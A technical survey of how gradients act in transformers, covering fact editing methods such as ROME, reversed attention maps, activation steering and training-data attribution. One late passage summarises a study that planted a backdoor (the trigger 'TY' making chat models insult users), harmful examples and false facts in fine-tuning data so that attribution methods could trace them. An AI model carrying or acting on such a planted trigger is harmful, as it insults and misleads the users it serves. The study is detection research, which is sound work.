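| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 |

Forward pass shift behaves much like fine-tuning the same layer. Both nearly always work on the edited prompt, work on a little under half of the paraphrases, and cut the neighbourhood score roughly in half. From the spread that Katz and colleagues report, the standard errors are about 1.3 points for the two paraphrase scores and 0.4 for the two neighbourhood scores, so the difference in paraphrase scores is probably real, but the difference in neighbourhood scores could easily be chance. The similarity between the methods would make sense if fine-tuning at that layer mostly writes the target into FF2.

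I would put more weight on the match if it held prompt by prompt, not just on average. Katz and colleagues don't report whether it does, and the two methods might succeed on different paraphrases. Perhaps any edit at layer 35 strong enough to work would give similar scores, whatever vector it wrote. Fine-tuning at layer 0 has a very different profile, so the layer matters a great deal. The same data could also test a sharper prediction from the formula for new inputs, that an edit reaches the paraphrases whose activations overlap most with a_n.

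Fine-tuning at layer 35 raises perplexity by about ten points, while the shift hardly changes it. So the shift damages predictions on neighbouring prompts but leaves those on general text almost intact. Overlap in active neurons would explain this, since a Wikipedia sentence should share fewer of them with a "plays for" prompt than another question about a footballer's team does. Katz and colleagues similarly suggest that the neighbourhood score is poor because the method edits activation patterns that similar prompts share.

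The neighbourhood scores are low even before editing, because GPT2-xl gets only 11.2% of these prompts right. The score therefore cannot detect leaks on the other 88.8%. If an edit changes the model's continuation of a neighbouring prompt from "the" to "Paris", the score stays the same because both answers are wrong.

Katz and colleagues call their method "on par" with the established editors on the edited prompt. In an appendix, they rank it joint first with ROME after excluding methods that damage the fluency of the model's text, using a cut-off of 620 on a measure of how varied the text is. The cut-off narrowly excludes fine-tuning at layer 35, the baseline with the highest efficacy, which scores 618.5, while forward pass shift scores 622.5.

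### Why ROME leaks less

ROME has the same efficacy as forward pass shift, but its edits carry over to 71.9% of paraphrases and hardly affect neighbouring prompts. Both methods change a single FF2 matrix by a single pair of vectors, but they choose the pair differently.

As *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) explains, methods of this family work in two steps. They first use gradient descent to find an output vector for the chosen layer that makes the model give the new answer, without touching any weights. They then solve for the weights that produce this vector. ROME does this at the last token of the subject, "Messi", where forward pass shift uses the last token of the prompt. If k is the input to FF2 there and r is the difference between the desired and the current output, ROME adds

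(C⁻¹k)ᵀ r / (k · C⁻¹k)

to FF2. The matrix C, according to *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), is typically an estimate from inputs to the layer that researchers collect by running the model on Wikipedia. It records which neurons tend to be active, and which are active together.

With this update, a new input a′ receives the fraction (a′ · C⁻¹k) / (k · C⁻¹k) of the edit, so neurons that are active in most texts count for less in the overlap. If the average squared activation over many texts in the earlier two-neuron layer is 4 for the first neuron and 0.25 for the second, with no correlation between them, then C⁻¹k is (0.5, 4) for k = (2, 1). The paraphrase (1, 1) now gets 90% of the edit, up from 60%, and the unrelated prompt (2, 0) gets 20%, down from 80%.

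The choice of vector makes no difference to the output on the edited input. *Learning without training* (2025) proves a general form of this result in a study of how a prompt's context can act like a temporary change to an MLP's weights. A rank-one update that moves the output by r on the input k can pair r with any vector that isn't at right angles to k, given the right scaling. Using k itself, as a gradient step does, makes the smallest change to the weights. ROME's choice makes a larger change to the weights, but it changes the outputs on the sampled Wikipedia inputs as little as possible. Efficacy is the same for all these updates, so comparing them requires the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores.

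The position of the write probably matters as much as C. A paraphrase about Messi still contains "Messi", while a neighbouring prompt has the same ending but a different subject. An edit written at the subject's last token is therefore more likely to carry over to paraphrases, and one written at the end of the prompt is more likely to carry over to neighbouring prompts. The table can't separate the effect of position from that of C, because ROME and forward pass shift differ in the position, the key and the written vector.

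ROME's position has a drawback that the neighbourhood score doesn't measure. The activations at "Messi" can't depend on later tokens, so the layer writes the same change whether the prompt continues with "plays for" or "was born in". Whether the model still gives the correct birthplace depends on how later layers use that change. *The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful and failed edits across several methods and finds that when an edit succeeds, attention in the middle and later layers contributes most to promoting the new answer.

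MEMIT's low efficacy in the table may come from its design. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) notes that ROME makes the most precise edits when there is a single fact to change. MEMIT finds a desired vector at an upper layer and then spreads the required change over several layers below it, in equal portions according to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026). *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) reverses this procedure. It searches for a vector at the first of the layers to be edited, then runs the model forward from there and uses the resulting vectors at the higher layers as targets. These targets are consistent with each other because the model computed them from one starting point.

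Forward pass shift needs no search, since it uses the target's row as its guess for what to write. *MobiEdit* (2025) keeps the search but drops the backward pass. It nudges the output vector back and forth along random directions, estimates the gradient from the resulting losses, and then makes a rank-one update. It is designed for phones, whose processors often support only forward passes.

### Editing or shifting the output

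Katz and colleagues present forward pass shift as a case study, not a rival to existing editing methods. They warn that what looks like editing in their results may be "output shifting", because checking whether the model gives the desired answer doesn't show how the edit affected similar prompts. They add that most editing benchmarks have this problem.

The warning applies most strongly to the efficacy score. At layer 35 the residual stream carries w_t directly to the output, where its dot product with itself raises the logit of "Paris". With a large enough learning rate, the edit is almost guaranteed to succeed on the edited prompt, whatever the model has stored about Messi. A model that had learned that Messi plays for a team in Paris should also change its answer about which country's league he plays in, and none of the scores in the table test that.

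*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) extends this doubt to the whole field, and its subtitle calls the success of model editing "illusory". It describes an edit as remapping one decisive token, often the last of the subject, to a layer output that leads to the new answer. By that description, ROME also shifts an output, but at an earlier position.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that fine-tuning has a reputation for editing models poorly because it was implemented badly. The paper's version, which trains only selected parts of the model, outperformed leading editors and handled up to 100,000 edits and models with up to 72 billion parameters. Fine-tuning's poor neighbourhood score in the table may therefore reflect one way of doing it, and a better way might not resemble forward pass shift so closely.

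Adding a penalty for unwanted changes can make fine-tuning more specific. *KLOD* (2026) raises the target's probability while penalizing changes to the relative probabilities of the other tokens and to all predictions at earlier positions in the prompt. The penalty has no effect in the first step because the model has not yet changed, so the penalty's gradient is zero. From the second step on, it adds error vectors that counteract the unwanted changes from the first. Imprint and shift describes only a single gradient step, so it does not include this correction.

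### Imitating the step through activations

The formula for new inputs describes a change to a layer's output, so one could add that change while the model runs instead of changing the weights. Adding a vector to a model's activations to alter its behaviour is called activation steering. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that weight updates and steering both inject a change into the hidden state, but generate it differently. Ordinary steering adds the same vector for every prompt, while the vector a weight update adds depends on the overlap.

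Sharma and Trivedi's method derives its vector from a gradient step. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, ask how the activations of a new prompt would change if the model took one gradient step on a few examples of the desired behaviour. Their answer has the same form as the formula above:

change ≈ −(η/N) · Σ_i κ_i · δ_i

where N is the number of examples, δ_i is the error vector of example i, and κ_i measures how strongly a step on that example affects the new prompt. If the step changed only one FF2 matrix, κ_i would be exactly a′ · a_i. For a whole model, computing it would require backpropagation for every new prompt, so they set it to 1.

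Every prompt then receives the same vector, the average error vector with its sign reversed. Sharma and Trivedi find that this works surprisingly well, and suggest this is because examples of one concept share a dominant gradient direction. On tests of whether a model shows a desired behaviour, they report success rates of up to 95% with a fiftieth of the examples that the best alternative needed. However, a constant κ removes all selectivity, so the method is useless for changing a fact about one footballer, though acceptable for a behaviour one wants everywhere, such as a more neutral tone.

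The second version still depends on the prompt. It runs the prompt once with the original weights and once with weights moved a tiny distance along the gradient, then scales up the difference between the activations. This avoids a backward pass for each new prompt, but it requires storing a gradient for potentially every weight in the model.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) works in the other direction, treating the effect of a prompt's context as a weight update and deriving that update as a gradient step. The loss is chosen so that its gradient is the negative of the required update. One can construct such a loss for any update, so the result doesn't show that reading a context resembles training on it.

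Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out where steering has to act to reproduce fine-tuning. For small changes, they split the effect of fine-tuning an MLP layer into two parts:

change in output ≈ a · ΔFF2 + Δa · FF2

Here ΔFF2 is the change to the second matrix, and Δa is the change in the activations from updating the matrices before it. Katz and colleagues call the first part the shift and the second the imprint. Steering the input to the MLP layer can imitate the imprint but has no counterpart to the shift, while steering the layer's output can account for both.

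Adila and colleagues steer after the whole block, once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. On average, this came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. They chose that point because, in the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output made up only 40–70% of the size of the block's output. Fine-tuning also changes what attention contributes, and steering the MLP alone would miss that change.

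## What the backward pass does to attention

A training step can change what an attention head carries from one position to another, through the value and output matrices, or which positions it attends to, through the query and key matrices. *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) shows that a step on the output matrix shifts the head's output just as a step on FF2 shifts the output of an MLP layer.

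The query and key matrices are harder to read. Their error vectors are only as long as the queries and keys, 64 entries in GPT-2, so the logit lens cannot be applied to them. But before computing these vectors, the backward pass computes a matrix that Katz and Wolf call reversed attention. It has one entry for every pair of positions, and researchers can display it as a map, like ordinary attention weights.

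### The derivative of an attention score

Take one head and one query, say at "for" in the Messi prompt, with attention weights A_j and values v_j. On the backward pass, an error vector e arrives at the head's weighted sum of values. Paying more attention to position j adds more of v_j, so the derivative of the loss with respect to A_j is

ẽ_j = e · v_j

If ẽ_j is positive, more attention to position j would raise the loss. But the weights always sum to one, so they cannot change independently. Raising the score s_k raises A_k and lowers every other weight:

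∂A_j/∂s_k = A_j · ([j = k] − A_k)

The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂s_k = Σ_j ẽ_j · A_j · ([j = k] − A_k) = A_k · (ẽ_k − Σ_j A_j · ẽ_j)

The last sum is the average of ẽ, weighted by attention. A score's derivative therefore depends on whether its position is better or worse than what the head already receives on average. The forward pass divides each dot product of query and key by the square root of the head's width, so the derivative for the raw dot product needs the same division. For all positions together,

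r = A ⊙ (ẽ − (ẽ · A) · 1) / √width

where 1 is a vector of ones. This r is one row of the reversed attention matrix R. Here is a query with three positions to choose from, before the scaling:

| Position | Attention A | ẽ | ẽ minus its average (0.3) | Entry of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −2 | −2.3 | −0.46 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.03 |

Subtracting these entries from the scores, with η = 1, changes the attention weights to about 0.51, 0.37 and 0.12. Position 3 gains a little even though its ẽ is zero, because zero is below the current average ẽ.

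Attention weights sum to one, but the entries of r sum to zero, so a row of r cannot strengthen one link without weakening another. An entry is zero wherever the attention is zero, so if a head ignores a token, its query and key matrices receive no signal to increase that attention, however useful the token would be. The whole row is zero when the head puts all its attention on one position, because the attention-weighted average then equals that position's own ẽ.

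Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same formula independently. They call the bracket, with its sign reversed, an advantage. In reinforcement learning, an advantage is how much better an action is than the current policy's average. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) also makes this comparison to reinforcement learning and treats the attention weights as the policy.

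### Which way queries and keys move

The raw score of query i and key j is q_i · k_j. Its derivative with respect to the query is the key, and its derivative with respect to the key is the query. So the error vectors are

for query i: R_i1 · k_1 + R_i2 · k_2 + … + R_in · k_n

for key j: R_1j · q_1 + R_2j · q_2 + … + R_nj · q_n

The forward pass uses attention weights to mix values, while the backward pass uses reversed attention to mix keys into an error for each query and queries into an error for each key.

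Gradient descent subtracts these errors. If R_ij is negative, the query and key move towards each other, and their dot product rises. An update therefore strengthens the links with negative entries and weakens those with positive entries.

Katz and Wolf's paper is inconsistent about what the sign of a gradient entry means. According to the main text, positive entries pull the weights towards the queries and keys that produced them, but according to the caption of the diagram for the same example, a query and a key move towards each other when their entry is negative. The caption is correct under the paper's update rule, W ← W − η · gradient. Katz and Wolf interpret the maps in their appendix consistently with the caption, and Agarwal and colleagues state that scores rise where the gradient is negative.

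The sign applies to each link separately, but keys overlap, much as token vectors do. Suppose the keys in the example are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The query's error vector is then (0.122, −0.306), and a step with η = 1 on the query alone changes the three dot products by −0.12, +0.09 and +0.31. Position 3 gains most, although its entry was only −0.03, because its key points mostly along the direction from the first key to the second. The keys also move, each by its own entry times the query, and this brings the result closer to the intended pattern.

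Reversed attention also leaves out half of the update, the half that changes the values. The error vector of value j is the sum of A_ij · e_i over the queries that attend to it, so it depends on the ordinary attention weights. In the example, if e has length one and the step moves the values directly with η = 1, ẽ_1 falls from 1 to 0.3 and ẽ_2 from −2 to −2.2. The harmful value changes most because the head attends to it most. One step may therefore do more to correct the value at position 1 than to reduce the head's attention to it, and a map of R would not show that.

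Agarwal and colleagues describe how the two halves interact over many steps. A query attends more to values that help it, and those values then move further in the direction that helps, which further strengthens the query's attention to them. Their analysis covers a single head, with simulations on toy tasks.

### Reading the maps

Katz and Wolf gave the smallest GPT-2 the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" with "tomato" as the target. They picked the head whose reversed attention had the second-largest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Its forward attention goes mostly to the first token, a line break. Its reversed attention is nearly empty except for the row of the last token, "of", where the entry for "tomato" stands out. By the sign rule, the update moves the query at "of" and the key at "tomato" closer together and pushes that query away from the key of the line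 break.

The entries in the row must sum to zero, and a position that holds most of the attention is the most likely to lose some. The line break could therefore have this entry even if it has nothing to do with tomatoes.

Attention heads in many models put much of their attention on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) found that on the backward pass, the gradient at the input to attention was also consistently most concentrated on the first token, both in pretrained models and in models trained from scratch for the study. The extra gradient came mainly through the keys and especially the values. This fits the formula for values, since the first token collects part of the error from every query that attends to it. The first token's query gradient was exactly zero because that token can attend only to itself.

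When Katz and Wolf changed the target to "cherry" and kept the prompt, the same head still had one of the largest norms, but the strongest link moved to "Cherry". The pattern therefore depends on the target. This is an easy example, though, because the target is already in the prompt. A head that passes on the identity of whatever token it attends to would produce the same map.

Their second example avoids this. Given "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", the largest GPT-2 answered "Florence". With "Florence" as the target, the map for the head with the largest norm, out of 1,200, strengthens the link from the end of the prompt to "Italy" and weakens the one to "France". With "Paris" as the target, a head in layer 30 had a positive entry at "Italy" and a negative one at "France", so the update favours France. With "Rome" as the target, the signs were reversed. The head's forward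 attention was the same in both cases and gave fairly high weight to both countries.

None of these cities appears in the prompt, so the signs must come from what the model has learned. The pattern for "Paris" requires the value at "France" to push the output towards "Paris" more than the value at "Italy" does. Meta's OPT-350m gave a similar map for "Paris" in the head with the largest norm. On the same colour scale, the map ranked 11th out of 384 already looked blank.

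This kind of map shows where the update would make a head attend, which may be very different from what the head does now. The tomato head currently attends mostly to the line break, and its reversed attention shows how training would repurpose it to retrieve "tomato". Katz and Wolf likewise caution that their maps do not necessarily explain a head's function.

### Ranking the heads

They also tested whether heads with large reversed attention matter for the model's answers. The test sets every head's output to zero, then restores the heads one at a time in a chosen order. With a good order, accuracy recovers early, which gives a large area under the curve (AUC) of accuracy against the percentage of heads restored.

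The 21 tasks use short pairs such as a country and its capital or a word and its antonym. In 15 of them, the model has to infer the relation from solved examples in the prompt, called shots. In the other six, a sentence in the prompt states the relation. For each task, Katz and Wolf averaged the norm of each head's reversed attention over 25 examples, ranked the heads by this average, and measured accuracy on separate examples.

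Their main comparison was with causal mediation, which intervenes on one head at a time and measures how much the output changes. They also ranked heads by the norm of their forward attention. The table gives the AUC for three tasks on the largest GPT-2, with one and five shots. Two of its rows, the reversed forward ranking and the ranking by layer, come from the appendix:

| Order in which heads return | Antonyms, 1 | Antonyms, 5 | Capitals, 1 | Capitals, 5 | Middle word of three, 1 | Middle word of three, 5 |
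|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Forward attention, largest first | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Forward attention, smallest first | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Last layer to first | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Causal mediation | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Reversed attention | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

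Of the six tasks in the main results for this model, causal mediation did better on four with one example in the prompt, and reversed attention did better on all six with five. Katz and Wolf observe that causal mediation does better when the model mostly fails at a task, and reversed attention does better when the model can do it. This makes sense if, on a task the model fails, the gradient gives more weight to heads that training would have to change than to heads that already contribute.

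Reversed attention also takes far less compute. For 25 examples on a model with 1,200 heads, it takes 25 forward and 25 backward passes, while causal mediation takes 30,000 forward passes because it needs one per head for each example. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) still uses causal mediation to rank heads, then patches the top-ranked ones together to steer a model's long answers.

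The appendix baselines make the result less impressive. Restoring heads from the last layer to the first uses no information about the task, yet it comes close to causal mediation on five-shot antonyms and beats it on the middle word. Some of reversed attention's lead over random order may come from favouring certain layers. Ranking the heads only within each layer would separate the effect of favouring layers from the effect of choosing heads within them.

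The main results also show forward attention only with heads restored from largest norm to smallest, which is its weaker order. A row of attention weights has its largest norm when all the weight is on one token, so this order tends to start with idle heads, which put their weight on the first token. With the smallest norms first, forward attention came much closer to reversed attention on Llama2-7B. It scored 0.58 on capitals with five solved examples in the prompt, against 0.56 for reversed attention, and with no examples it scored higher on three of the six tasks stated as sentences.

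Katz and Wolf acknowledge that other gradient-based methods might do as well or better, but did not test any. One candidate follows from their formula. To a first approximation, removing a head changes the loss by −(ẽ · A) at each position, which is the attribution score for setting the head's output to zero. Reversed attention subtracts ẽ · A, the attention-weighted average of ẽ. A head with ẽ = (−2, −2, −2) lowers the loss whichever position it attends to, and removing it would raise the loss by about 2, but its reversed attention is zero. Ranking heads by −(ẽ · A) needs the same two passes and corresponds more directly to a test that removes heads, so it is the most needed comparison.

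### Adding the map to the forward pass

If reversed attention shows how a head's attention should change, adding that change directly should improve the model's answers without updating the weights. Katz and Wolf call this method attention patching. They average each head's reversed attention over 25 training examples, multiply it by −30, and add it to the head's attention map when the model runs on a new example. The negative multiplier is a further check on the sign rule.

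The entries are derivatives for the raw scores, but adding them to the attention weights also lowers the loss, at least for small steps. In the three-position example, adding −η · r to the weights changes the loss by about

−η · (1 · 0.49 + (−2) · (−0.46) + 0 · (−0.03)) = −1.41η

The 1.41 is the variance of ẽ under the attention weights, so it can't be negative. The patched weights still sum to one because the entries of r sum to zero. However, a large multiplier can make some patched weights negative, unlike the weights a softmax produces.

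These are some of the accuracies on the largest GPT-2:

| Task | Shots in the prompt | Unpatched | Forward attention added | Reversed attention added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Antonyms | 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Antonyms | 5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Capitalise the word | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Capitalise the word | 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Middle word of three | 0 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
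| Middle word of three | 10 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A prompt without solved examples gives the model a word but no hint of what to do with it, so zero accuracy without the patch is expected. The patch supplies that hint, but it is derived from 25 examples with known answers. The patched model's 0.94 accuracy on capitalisation is therefore better compared with the 0.99 that the unpatched model reached with ten solved examples in the prompt.

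The forward-attention baseline is also weak. Katz and Wolf add the average forward map with a multiplier of 1. If they add it after the softmax, as their description suggests, each row sums to two. That alone could disrupt the model and may explain the drop from 0.97 to 0.00 on the middle word.

The method needs prompts of the same length and format because each entry of the map refers to a pair of positions, regardless of the words there. Katz and Wolf therefore picked one set of equally long examples for each task. This makes some tasks much easier. When the task is to find the middle word of three, that word is always in the same position, so a map that directs the last token there solves the task without any understanding of "middle". Antonyms are a better test because the model still has to produce a word that is not in the prompt.

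Patching did little where the model lacked the ability. On translation from English to French, the unpatched model scored 0.01 with five or ten shots, and the patched one never exceeded 0.03. This is consistent with the idea that redirecting attention brings out what the rest of the model can already do, but the results on naming a landmark's country are not. The model scored 0.47 on that task with five shots, and patching lowered this to 0.44. Without shots, the patched score stayed at 0.00. Katz and Wolf present the method as a check that the maps reflect useful attention, and note that ordinary gradient descent on the weights works better.

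Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, did something similar with an image model, optimising only its attention maps. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, they used the "zebra" logit as the loss, so that gradient descent would lower it. Attention gradually moved from the zebra to the elephant, as the sign rule predicts. However, they tracked this shift with maps weighted by the same kind of gradient, so the agreement is partly a result of how they measured it.

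### Checking the gradient by forcing a head to look

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. When a model translates "it" into German, the correct pronoun depends on the gender of a noun that may be several sentences back. They forced one head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a chosen link, such as the one from the pronoun to that noun, and measured whether the model preferred the correct translation more often. After testing every combination of head and link, they knew which ones help and could check whether gradients would have found the same ones.

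They used the derivatives with respect to the attention weights, ẽ, rather than the full reversed attention. This suits their purpose, because ẽ can be large for a token that the head currently ignores.

The average precision of the rankings, which is 1 when all the helpful combinations come first, depended heavily on the loss. With the ordinary loss, −log p of the correct word, it was below 0.04 in six of seven settings. With a loss that compares the correct word with the wrong alternatives, it was between 0.45 and 0.68. This is probably because the ordinary loss also rewards changes that make every pronoun more probable, while the comparison cancels out their effect.

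Katz and Wolf compute their maps from a loss on the target alone, so the result weakens the evidence that a head with a negative entry would help the model choose correctly if it attended to that position. It does not overturn their ranking test, which measures which existing heads matter and ignores signs. In the example with Italy and France, the loss could instead compare "Paris" with "Rome", which would remove the effect of whatever the two cities have in common.

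Maka and colleagues also recomputed the gradients of three heads with their attention set to eleven levels between 1% and 99%. Averaged over the dataset, the gradients changed steadily with the level of attention, but in individual examples they rose and fell and even changed sign. A map from one prompt therefore describes only the effect of small changes to the current attention weights. An average over many prompts is more reliable for predicting the effect of a large change. Katz and Wolf's patches use such averages, but their tomato and Italy maps do not.

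Maka and colleagues used the averaged gradients only to filter combinations, then tested the top 3% by forcing the attention. This reduced the computation needed for the analysis by more than 96%. They also found heads that attend strongly to a relevant link but hardly affect accuracy. In the translation model EuroLLM 1.7B, setting one such head's attention anywhere from 1% to 99% made no significant difference, probably because other heads perform the same function.

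Finally, they selected four combinations of head and link, involving three heads, and trained the query and key matrices of the head in each combination to strengthen the link. The results were mixed. For one head, forcing the attention had raised accuracy on the pronoun test by 2.84 percentage points, and training raised it by 2.72. For another, forcing had raised accuracy by 3.58 points, but training raised it by only 1.00.

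## Comparing the gradients of many training examples

A model can pick up a habit, such as answering in bulleted lists, that it would not learn from any single training document. The gradient from a document with a list about healthy eating reflects the list format, the word "vegetables" and everything else the model predicted badly. Someone reading that gradient alone could not tell which part of it other documents share.

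Suppose that each document's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 0.1, which is the same for every document, and an individual part of length 1. Suppose also that the individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. The shared part then makes up about 1% of the squared length of any one gradient. Over 400 documents, the shared parts add up to a vector of length 40, while the individual parts add up to one of length only 20 because they are at right angles. Training on all the documents would mainly teach the model the habit they share, although someone reading any one gradient would have missed it.

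### When two examples reinforce each other

Take one weight matrix and two training examples. The first has inputs x_i and error vectors δ_i, and the second has inputs y_j and error vectors ε_j. The formula for how an update to FF2 affects new inputs holds for any weight matrix, so a gradient step on the first example changes the matrix's output at token j of the second by

−η · Σ_i (x_i · y_j) · δ_i

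Taking the dot product with ε_j converts this change in the output into a change in the loss. Adding up over the second example's tokens gives

change in the second example's loss ≈ −η · Σ_i Σ_j (x_i · y_j)(δ_i · ε_j)

The double sum is the overlap of the two gradients. Multiplying the two gradient matrices entry by entry and adding up the products gives the same number. If the overlap is positive, training on either example also lowers the loss on the other.

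In the two-neuron layer from earlier, the edit towards "Paris" has these overlaps with three other examples, assuming the model starts from the same probabilities each time:

| Second example | Overlap of inputs | Overlap of errors | Overlap of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase, target "Paris" | 3 | 1.42 | 4.27 |
| The same prompt, target "Barcelona" | 5 | −0.26 | −1.28 |
| A prompt that activates neither neuron, target "Paris" | 0 | 1.42 | 0 |

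With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that the edit lowers the loss on the paraphrase by 0.43, and the exact decrease is 0.41. The edit raises the loss on the prompt with the target "Barcelona", because the inputs point in similar directions but the errors point in opposing ones. It leaves the loss on the last prompt unchanged, even though the target is the same.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) derives the same double sum. As in *AlphaToken*, using this sum avoids building the gradient matrices. For an MLP matrix of the largest GPT-2, this saves memory on texts of up to about 2,260 tokens. The paper also derives a correction for examples in the same batch. If several of them push the weights in the same direction and the loss curves upwards in that direction, each one contributes less than you would estimate from its overlap alone.

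### Tracing an output to training examples

Researchers mostly use these overlaps to ask which training examples led to a particular output, called the query. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method that computes the overlap between the query and a training example at several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies each overlap by the learning rate and adds up the results. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual effects of each step on the loss had a correlation of 0.978. Barez and colleagues caution that relying on a few checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate.

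Influence functions are older and ask a different question: how would the query's loss change if one gave a training example slightly more or less weight and trained the model to convergence again? Their score is

g_query · H⁻¹ · g_train

where the g's are gradients and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Where the loss curves sharply, the other training examples resist any change to the weights, so the inverse of H reduces the score in those directions.

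For one MLP matrix of the largest GPT-2, H would have about 100 trillion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) made the calculation feasible for language models with an approximation called EK-FAC. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) explains that the approximation starts by treating a layer's inputs and error vectors as independent. H then splits into the covariance matrix A of the inputs and the covariance matrix S of the errors, and each pair of tokens contributes

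(x_i · A⁻¹ y_j)(δ_i · S⁻¹ ε_j)

The factor A⁻¹ discounts common input directions, as C⁻¹ does in ROME. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each direction.

The scores are not always reliable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports poor results on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for both EK-FAC and its own method, though the search covered only 400 training examples. Repeating the EK-FAC computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

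Influence functions are also poorly suited to studying a model's habits. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near-copies from the training data probably has no effect, even if the copies together have a large effect. If 400 documents teach a model to write lists, it would still write lists after training on 399 of them.

### Matching representations instead of weight gradients

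In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace bad outputs to training examples without using weight gradients. For each example, they record the activation at the last prompt token and the error vector at the first response token, both from a single layer. They join the two vectors into a signature, then rank the training examples by their signatures' cosine similarity to that of the bad output.

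The dot product of two signatures adds the similarity of the activations to the similarity of the errors, whereas the overlap of two weight gradients multiplies them. A training example with a similar prompt can therefore rank high even if it teaches an unrelated response. The longer of the activation and error vectors also counts for more unless they are rescaled first, which the paper doesn't describe doing. Still, the combined signature found harmful examples better than either vector alone.

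They tested the method on three chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, after planting bad examples in the fine-tuning data:

- For harmful content, they mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones.
- For the backdoor, they took 5,000 clean examples, added the trigger "TY" to 5% of the prompts and put an insult in the responses.
- For false facts, they mixed 900 clean examples with 100 that replaced silver (Ag) with sodium (Na), or Canada with Korea.

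Together, the planted examples caused the behaviour. Models fine-tuned on clean data never insulted the user when the trigger appeared, while those trained with the backdoor did so more than 99% of the time.

The table shows how many of the 100 highest-ranked training examples were planted ones, on average, for Llama2-7B. LESS is an earlier method that compares gradients by cosine similarity after an Adam-style rescaling:

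| Method | Harmful content | Backdoor | Silver | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Influence functions | 5.6 | 5.3 | 34.7 | 27.6 |
| TracIn | 11.3 | 6.5 | 36.7 | 33.8 |
| LESS | 42.5 | 8.5 | 17.7 | 21.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 99.6 | 99.9 | 93.9 | 92.0 |

Influence functions did no better than chance on the first two tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to the length of the responses. They average each example's gradient over its tokens, and short responses have larger gradients, which distorts any score based on dot products. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) corrects for such distortion by dividing each score by the size of the training example's gradient. In Li and colleagues' tests, normalising TracIn's gradients raised its score on harmful content from 11.3 to 28.1 but lowered it on silver from 36.7 to 24.3.

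The size of the gap is uncertain. LESS found 42.5 planted examples in the top 100 in this comparison but 85.1 in a separate comparison of running times, although both used harmful content and Llama2-7B. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The planted examples may also have been easy to recognise. Li and colleagues generally recommend using the last layer, where the error vector mostly encodes the word the model should have produced. If harmful responses tend to open with "Sure", as one of the paper's examples does, matching that word could find many of them. A plain text search would have been a useful baseline, especially for a backdoor whose trigger and insult are the same each time.

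The tests show that the method finds training examples of the same kind as the bad output. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that it identifies examples that "causally influence" the model, but they did not test this by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining. They also leave open whether the method would work for subtle biases that build up over a great many examples.

### Gradient Atoms

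Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, looks for what many documents teach together, without starting from a query. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) had already grouped individual next-token predictions by the similarity of their gradients, on the assumption, which it called likely unrealistic, that each prediction uses only one skill. Rosser's method lets several components contribute to each document's gradient:

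1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each document for all trainable weights.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the gradient's components along the top 50 directions from EK-FAC, and divide each component by the square root of the curvature in that direction.
3. Scale every result to length one. Then search for a set of vectors, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each document's gradient.
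4. For each atom, take the 20 documents that use it most and average the cosine similarities between their original gradients. This average is the atom's coherence.
5. Reverse the projection in step 2 to turn the atom into a change to the weights, then add or subtract a multiple of it to steer the model.

The division in step 2 keeps directions of high curvature from dominating the search. It also connects the method to influence functions. Both gradients are divided by √curvature in each direction, so each term of their dot product is divided by the curvature. This is the same correction that H⁻¹ makes in influence functions, but only along the directions that step 2 keeps.

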